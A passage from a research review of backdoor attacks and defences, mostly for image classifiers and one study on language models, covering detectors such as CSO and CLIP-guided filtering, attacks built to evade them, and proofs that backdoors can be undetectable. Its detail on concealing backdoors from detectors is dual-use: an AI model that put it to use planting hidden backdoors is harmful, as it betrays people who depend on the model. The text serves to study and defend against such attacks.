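A small footprint in one space therefore does not reliably indicate a small footprint in the others. Tajalli and colleagues also describe a trade-off in which attacks with subtle triggers tend to leave a larger footprint inside the model. The evidence for this is weaker, since both negative averages have intervals that include zero. One pair of metrics does show a clear negative relation, as triggers that change the image less in total tend to have a higher TUP. This may reflect the type of trigger, because a small patch alters few pixels and the model may need only a few channels to detect it.

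They also ran ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. After adjusting for the dataset and the initial attack success rate, they found that a small footprint helped an attack mainly against defences that examine the same space. For example, a small parameter footprint helped against defences that prune suspicious channels. No metric predicted the results of all ten defences, so evading one defence is poor evidence that an attack would evade another.

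A defender can't use most of these measurements directly, because they require the trigger or the poisoned samples. UCLC is the exception, since it needs only the model's weights. On CIFAR-10 with 0.3% poison, UCLC was 9.91 for Adaptive-Patch and 7.70 for Adaptive-Blend, compared with 6.09 for a clean model. But it was only 5.76 for plain Blend, and it typically varied by about 17% between training runs. A high value might therefore justify a closer look at a model, but a normal value wouldn't show that the model has no backdoor.

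### Searching the finished model for the trigger

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) looks for backdoors in the model instead of the training data. The defender has a trained model and ten clean images per class, but no access to the training set. The method, CSO, tests whether the model has a backdoor and identifies the target class, but it doesn't identify poisoned samples.

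CSO is an addition to existing detectors and worked best with one called MMBD. For each class, MMBD searches for an artificial input that gives the class the largest possible lead over all others. A backdoored network overfits to its trigger, so the target class tends to reach an unusually large lead. But a clean class with distinctive features can also reach a large lead, and a weak backdoor may not add enough to stand out. CSO therefore keeps the class's normal features out of the search:

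1. For each class, the defender learns a mask that picks out the features the network needs to recognize clean images of that class.
2. The defender repeats MMBD's search with a penalty for inputs whose features resemble those of the clean images.
3. The defender flags the model if one class still reaches an exceptional lead.

A linear classifier shows why this should work. Training makes the weight vector of a clean class a weighted sum of its training images, so an input at right angles to all of those images scores zero. The target class has an extra term:

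w = γ₁y₁ + γ₂y₂ + … + αb

The y's are clean training images and b is a triggered image. An input at right angles to the clean images can still match the part of b that they lack, so the score stays above zero. Weakening the trigger shrinks this part, but a working backdoor needs some of it.

CSO with MMBD identified the backdoor and its target class in 98% of trials on ten Adaptive-Blend models, which had an average attack success rate of 90.6%. It wrongly flagged clean models in 4% of trials. This is strong evidence that Adaptive-Blend leaves a usable trace, at least in the networks tested, although ten models are a small sample.

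Yang and colleagues then built an attack to violate the method's main assumption, that the trigger's features differ from those of the target class. They chose dogs as the target class and used pieces of a dog's face as the trigger. At the highest opacity, triggered images resembled clean dogs almost as closely as clean dogs resembled each other (0.64 compared with 0.67 on the paper's similarity measure). CSO still detected the backdoor in 90% of trials. The trigger was plainly visible at that opacity, so the attack was also much less concealed in the image itself.

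A simpler, mixed-label attack did better. It is essentially TaCT, the source-specific attack, with a patch as the trigger. Throughout the next table, payload samples make up 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The third column shows how often the trigger also works on classes the attacker didn't intend.

| Conservatism samples | ASR on the source class | Success on other classes | Detected by CSO |
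|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 54.3% | 96% |
| 0.05% | 93.6% | 29.3% | 76% |
| 0.1% | 92.1% | 24.6% | 70% |
| 0.2% | 87.1% | 12.5% | 62% |
| 0.3% | 88.9% | 11.8% | 46% |

With 0.3% conservatism samples, CSO misses the attack more often than it catches it, and the attack success rate falls by only about three points. On two other networks, CSO catches the mixed-label version in only 36% of trials for VGG-16 and 20% for a vision transformer.

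CSO and the better clustering defences seem to miss different attacks. SPECTRE and SCAn removed all of TaCT's payload on CIFAR-10 but almost none of Adaptive-Blend's in ResNet-20, whereas CSO did much better on Adaptive-Blend than on the TaCT-like attack. The experiments used different triggers and networks, so this comparison is only suggestive. A defender with both the training data and the model could run both kinds of test, and the attacker would then have to evade both with the same poison.

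### Checking the labels with an outside model

An ordinary payload sample has the wrong label, and no change in latent space can correct it. If a picture of a truck is labelled as a deer, the image and label still don't match. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, use this mismatch to clean a training set. The defender needs no trusted images, only the suspect data, the model trained on it and CLIP, a public model that was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions and can classify pictures from the class names alone.

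Both models give each training image the score

−ln p(label)

where p is the probability the model assigns to the label in the dataset. If CLIP gives the truck a 0.1% probability of being a deer, the score is 6.9. A real deer that CLIP recognizes with 90% probability scores 0.1. Xu and colleagues call this score entropy, but it measures disagreement with the label and not how spread out the prediction is.

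The defence flags as suspicious the images with the top 10% of CLIP scores and the 10% with the lowest scores from the suspect model after five passes over the data. The second check is meant to catch correctly labelled poison, which a network tends to learn unusually fast because the trigger makes the label easy to predict. The defender then retrains the model on images that both scores mark as clean and makes it unlearn the labels of the suspicious ones, using CLIP's predictions as a guide.

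Across eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell from 97.2% to 0.2%. Xu and colleagues did not test Adaptive-Blend, but they used two of its ideas to simulate an attacker who knows the defence. This attack keeps every label correct and uses a wave pattern as the trigger, weakened by randomly removing half of its 16 pieces, lowering its opacity, or both. Many images with weak triggers escaped the filter, but those with strong triggers didn't, and the ASR after the defence was at most 2.4%.

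Another attack tried to confuse CLIP by mixing images of two classes and labelling the result as a third. The defence reduced its ASR to at most 1.2%. This was a fairly easy test, because CLIP may split its probability between the two classes in the picture, but nothing in the picture favours the third. An attacker could instead select images that resemble the target class, as He and colleagues' boundary sampling does, and CLIP might then give the false label a higher probability.

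Adaptive-Blend would probably do badly here, since its payload samples are randomly chosen images with false labels. Using very little poison wouldn't help much either, because CLIP's score for an image hardly depends on how many others are poisoned. These are predictions from the design, not measured results.

The defence depends on how well the outside model performs the task. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, CLIP classified 13.4% of images correctly, and BppAttack's attack success rate remained at 100%. Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on how many poisoned samples the filter misses. The bound assumes that the scores of clean and poisoned samples already differ, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could make them the same.

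### Other places to look

Several recent detectors do not rely on last-layer clusters or low entropy. *TED-LaST* (2025) tracks how an input's representation changes from layer to layer and is designed to detect attacks that deliberately suppress latent separation. The related-work section of *SCR* describes others. FLARE looks for revealing features in several layers' activations, AGPD uses activation gradients, and PSBD measures how predictions shift when the defender randomly switches off neurons.

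Attackers can avoid some of these signals more easily than others. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani, 2025) searches suspect images for pixels that vary unusually little from one image to the next, because a fixed trigger looks the same in every image. Adaptive-Blend uses a different random half of its trigger picture each time, which should weaken this signal.

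### Attackers who know the detector

Attackers may be able to adapt to any new test that defenders propose, as they did when they designed Adaptive-Blend to evade clustering. Tajalli and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also optimize directly against their own metrics. A detector's result on Adaptive-Blend therefore shows only that it catches an attack designed to evade a different defence. Three of the recent defences were also tested against attackers who knew how they worked.

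| Defence | What the defender needs | Informed attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSO | the model and ten clean images per class | trigger made of target-class features | detected in 90% to 100% of trials |
| CLIP-guided separation | the training set, the model and CLIP | partial wave pattern; mixed images | ASR at most 2.4% |
| Decoy shortcuts | control of its own training | poisoned features pulled towards clean ones | ASR cut from 80.8% to 1.9% |

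The last row comes from *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), which presents a defence that steers poisoned and clean samples into separate branches of the network during training. The paper's informed attacker conceals the signature by adding a term to the training loss, and the concealment largely disappears when the victim trains without that term. The result therefore doesn't carry over to Adaptive-Blend, which conceals its signature through the training data.

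The designers of each defence chose the attacks used to test it, and they tried only a few. The mixed-label results show how much this matters. A simple data-only attack, which its creators describe as a general challenge for detectors, hurt CSO far more than the attack aimed at CSO's central assumption. CSO's designers also did not combine the two attacks by adding correctly labelled samples to the dog-face trigger.

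An attacker who adapts to a new detector shows only that the attack can avoid that detector. The poison may still be distinguishable from clean data. A working backdoor must leave some difference, because the trigger changes the model's prediction and anyone who has the trigger can observe this. To show that the signature has disappeared, an attacker would have to rule out any difference that a defender could find without the trigger. Repeated success against individual tests can't establish that, and none of the data-only attacks examined here comes with a broader argument. CSO found the Adaptive-Blend backdoor without the trigger, the training data or any poisoned sample, which is evidence that such a difference remains in that attack.

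## Whether the answer depends on what the attacker controls

Adaptive-Blend changes only the training data. An attacker who trains the model or edits its weights has more options, so the claim that a backdoor must be separable in latent space could be false for that attacker and true for one who only supplies data. The claim has three versions:

- Every possible backdoored model represents triggered inputs differently from clean members of the target class, however the attacker made it.
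- Every model that comes from ordinary training on poisoned data does so.
- The attacks that researchers have tried so far do so.

A single new attack can disprove the version of the claim that covers only known attacks, and Adaptive-Blend did so for four clustering defences on one network. The two broader versions also cover attacks that nobody has built, so they need a general argument, which the quadratic-neuron theory doesn't provide.

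### Writing inseparability into the loss

An early attack on the broadest version came from Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*. Their attacker controls training and adds a second network, the discriminator, which receives an image's latent representation and predicts whether the image carries the trigger. The discriminator trains to reduce its own error, while the classifier trains to minimize

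L(f(x), y) − λ L_D(D(H(x)), B(x))

Here L is the ordinary classification loss, H(x) is the latent representation, D is the discriminator, L_D is its loss, and B(x) is 1 for triggered images and 0 for clean ones. Because of the minus sign, the classifier's loss falls when the discriminator makes mistakes. The weight λ was between 10 and 50.

The two groups can match only within the target class, but that is enough to defeat clustering defences.

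Tan and Shokri put a white square in the corner of 5% of the training images and ran Spectral Signatures on the resulting models. The table shows how much of the poison remained in the target class. The "random" column gives the share that would remain if the defender removed the same number of images at random.

| Network and dataset | Poison left, ordinary training | Poison left, with discriminator | Poison left, random | ASR after retraining |
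|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.7% | 63.0% | 54% | 1.1% → 97.3% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 46.9% | 54% | 1.5% → 97.3% |
| DenseNet, GTSRB | 1.5% | 68.5% | 31% | 0.0% → 89.9% |
| VGG, GTSRB | 0.6% | 54.4% | 31% | 0.3% → 90.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the defence did about as well as chance. On GTSRB, it did much worse than chance because the discriminator had reversed the signature without erasing it, so the poisoned images had systematically lower outlier scores than the clean ones. With DenseNet, the 31% of images with the lowest scores included 68.5% of the poisoned ones.

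Activation Clustering gave similar results. Tan and Shokri scored it with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when the two clusters match the poisoned and clean groups exactly and about 0 when the match is random. Ordinary training gave at least 0.979 in all four cases. Training with the discriminator gave 0.0006 for VGG on CIFAR-10, 0.18 and 0.27 for DenseNet, and 0.64 for VGG on GTSRB. Only the VGG result on CIFAR-10 comes close to the description by Qi and colleagues, who list this attack among those that made poisoned and clean samples completely indistinguishable by controlling training.

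The concealment is also in the weights, not the data. The training set still contains images with an ordinary white square and false labels, and both defences examined the attacker's model. A defender who trained a new model on the same data would get the ordinary backdoor, which both defences removed almost completely. The attack therefore works on customers who have to rely on the model they receive.

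### Changing only the last layer

*Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the attacker less control. The customer starts with a trusted clean model and lets the attacker fine-tune only its last layer, which has about 5,000 of the model's 11 million parameters on CIFAR-10. The attacker finds points in latent space between the target class and other classes, labels them as the target class, and retrains the last layer so that the target class covers more of the gap. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker computes a separate faint perturbation for each image, which moves the image's representation into the gap.

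On CIFAR-10, the adjusted Rand index was 0.48, compared with 0.74 for BadNets and 0.99 for an image-warping attack, and the attack success rate was 100%. On Tiny ImageNet, the index was 0.40, compared with 1.00 for both other attacks, and the attack success rate was 94%. At an index of 0.48, clustering still recovers much of the division, and Zhang and colleagues concede that attacks designed for latent stealth may hide better.

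The layers that compute the latent representation haven't changed, so the hiding comes from the perturbation. Moving a CIFAR-10 image all the way to the target class, which should fool a clean model too, took an average perturbation of 2.90 (in Euclidean distance). Moving it into the gap took an average of 1.28, so the backdoor roughly halves the change an attacker has to make to each image.

### Proofs that a model looks clean

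These experiments show only that particular defences failed, whereas *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that whole classes of defence must fail. The attacker in the paper returns a classifier and keeps a secret key, which they can use to change any input slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. The paper gives two kinds of construction.

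One backdoor construction works for any classifier. The attacker adds a circuit that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest, and changes the output if it is. If one-way functions exist (functions easy to compute but hard to invert), nobody without the signing key can efficiently find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ. This property is called black-box undetectability because it holds against defenders who can only query the model. A defender who reads the weights may still notice the circuit.

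The other is white-box undetectable, which means that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from a clean one, even with all its weights and training data. The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer of random features, such as

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)))

The attacker uses the customer's data and training algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. An honest trainer draws each gᵢ from a normal distribution and then fits the weights wᵢ. The attacker draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks normal but hides a secret direction. Adding the key to an input shifts every cosine by half a period, which flips the sign of every feature and therefore the classification. To detect the hidden direction, a defender would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard.

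A version for networks with ReLU units, the most common kind of artificial neuron, relies on the assumption that sparse principal component analysis is hard. That is the problem of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few coordinates. Neither version covers a deep network that learns its own features.

### Extending the idea to modern networks

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad et al., 2026) adapts the ReLU construction to ResNet18 and a vision transformer. The attacker trains the model normally, finds the latent direction that best separates a source class from a target class, and strengthens the weights along it in the output layer only. The attacker then optimizes an input pattern that pushes source images along this direction.

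The tests covered 16 pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 and three medical image datasets. The attack success rate was between 85% and 100%, but the same patterns often fooled the clean model too.

| Network and classes | ASR, clean model | ASR, backdoored model | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, basophil → eosinophil (blood cells) | 19% | 96% | 98% → 98% |
| ResNet18, ship → truck | 33% | 93% | 94% → 91% |
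| ResNet18, background → debris (tissue slides) | 53% | 85% | 93% → 84% |
| Vision transformer, car → truck | 91% | 95% | 95% → 94% |

Eggen and colleagues call the loss of clean accuracy minimal, which is fair for most of the transformer models, but a drop of nine points is not minimal. Neural Cleanse detected none of the 16 backdoors. This is weak evidence of stealth, because each backdoor works on one source class, and Neural Cleanse had already done no better than guessing against TaCT. Pruning the network left an ASR of 44% to 100%, and limiting the size of the weights left 35% to 100%. The tests did not include STRIP or a clustering defence.

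The proof doesn't apply to these networks because it requires random weights and a random secret direction. Here, training shapes the weights, and a defender can estimate the direction from the two classes. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that detection is still infeasible in practice for a defender who can't train a clean model for comparison. Their conjecture covers only the change in the weights, not the input pattern.

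### Once the defender has a triggered input

A model can provably look clean to someone without the trigger even though its triggered inputs are detectable. In the signature construction, the weights contain the public key used to check signatures. A defender who finds the key can run the same check on every input and flag all the triggered ones, but still can't create one.

The cosine network is exposed in a different way. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, a single triggered input is enough for an observer to activate the backdoor on any other input, because the attacker always adds the same key. The sign flip should also show in latent space. For two clean inputs x and z, the product of their features averages about

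½ exp(−2π²‖x − z‖²)

This is never negative. A triggered version of x has the opposite signs, so its product with clean inputs close to x is negative. With enough features and similar clean inputs for comparison, a defender could flag the triggered input. A model can therefore be provably indistinguishable from a clean one even when its triggered inputs can be distinguished from clean inputs.

However, having the triggered input doesn't always help the defender. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which the attacker chooses a function, receives a randomly drawn trigger, and changes the function's output on that trigger and almost nowhere else. The defender gets either the original function with a random input or the changed function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

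If the function belongs to a class that an algorithm can learn efficiently, the defender can detect a backdoor. The defender labels fresh inputs with the suspect function, learns a substitute from them, and compares the outputs of both functions on the suspicious input. A substitute learned from few enough samples will probably miss a change that affects only rare inputs, so a disagreement points to a backdoor. Repeating this process and taking a majority vote makes the test reliable.

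If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (a form of program scrambling) exist, no efficient defender can do meaningfully better than guessing for general circuits of moderate size. A neural network can compute any such circuit, and the defender may examine its latent representations. Under these assumptions, then, not every possible backdoored model is detectably separable. However, the counterexample is an obfuscated program with a backdoor for one input, which doesn't resemble anything that training on poisoned data is known to produce.

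### What remains open for a data-only attacker

A data-only attacker has to put triggered images into the training set, so a defender who holds that set also has those images but doesn't know which they are. Goldwasser and colleagues thought such poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, and cited the success of spectral defences. Adaptive-Blend weakens that argument, since Spectral Signatures missed most of its payload on ResNet-20.

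Qi and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether a data-only attacker can make poisoned and clean samples completely indistinguishable in latent space, which their own attacks did not achieve. Two later works are relevant to the question but do not settle it.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that poisoned data can be impossible to distinguish from natural data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other images then made the trained model more likely to classify them as "cat". An unpoisoned dataset could also contain many cats in hats, so a defender can call these images poison only by assuming something about what natural data look like. Latent separability is one such assumption. The cats in hats might still form their own cluster, but so might any natural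 subgroup, and a cluster test couldn't show which one an attacker had planted.

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, meaning the one for which each additional training example containing it changes the model's output most. They reason that any stronger natural feature would make a better trigger than the attacker's. An attacker who deliberately keeps the attack success rate low would violate this assumption too.

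Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, comes closer to a general limit on attackers who control only the training data. Suppose the rule that decides which inputs are triggers reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned data. If training on those examples installs the backdoor, the same training procedure can also be used to learn the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore train a model that recognizes triggers about as accurately as the backdoored one. It also follows that poisoning can't install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

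Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's model applied it with 86% to 94% accuracy after 10,000 triggered examples, and the defender's model recognized triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both accuracies stayed at about 50%, although the attacker's models had memorized most of their training examples.

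Under the theorem, if an attacker can install a backdoor by poisoning labels, a defender with enough labelled examples of triggered inputs can efficiently learn to recognize the trigger. The theorem still allows triggered inputs to match clean ones in the victim's latent space, since the defender's new model could recognize the trigger in the pixels. It requires training and test inputs to follow the same distribution and labels to follow a fixed rule, so it doesn't cover Adaptive-Blend, which uses weakened triggers in training and random labels. Most importantly, Kaneko assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which a defender with a poisoned training set still has to find.
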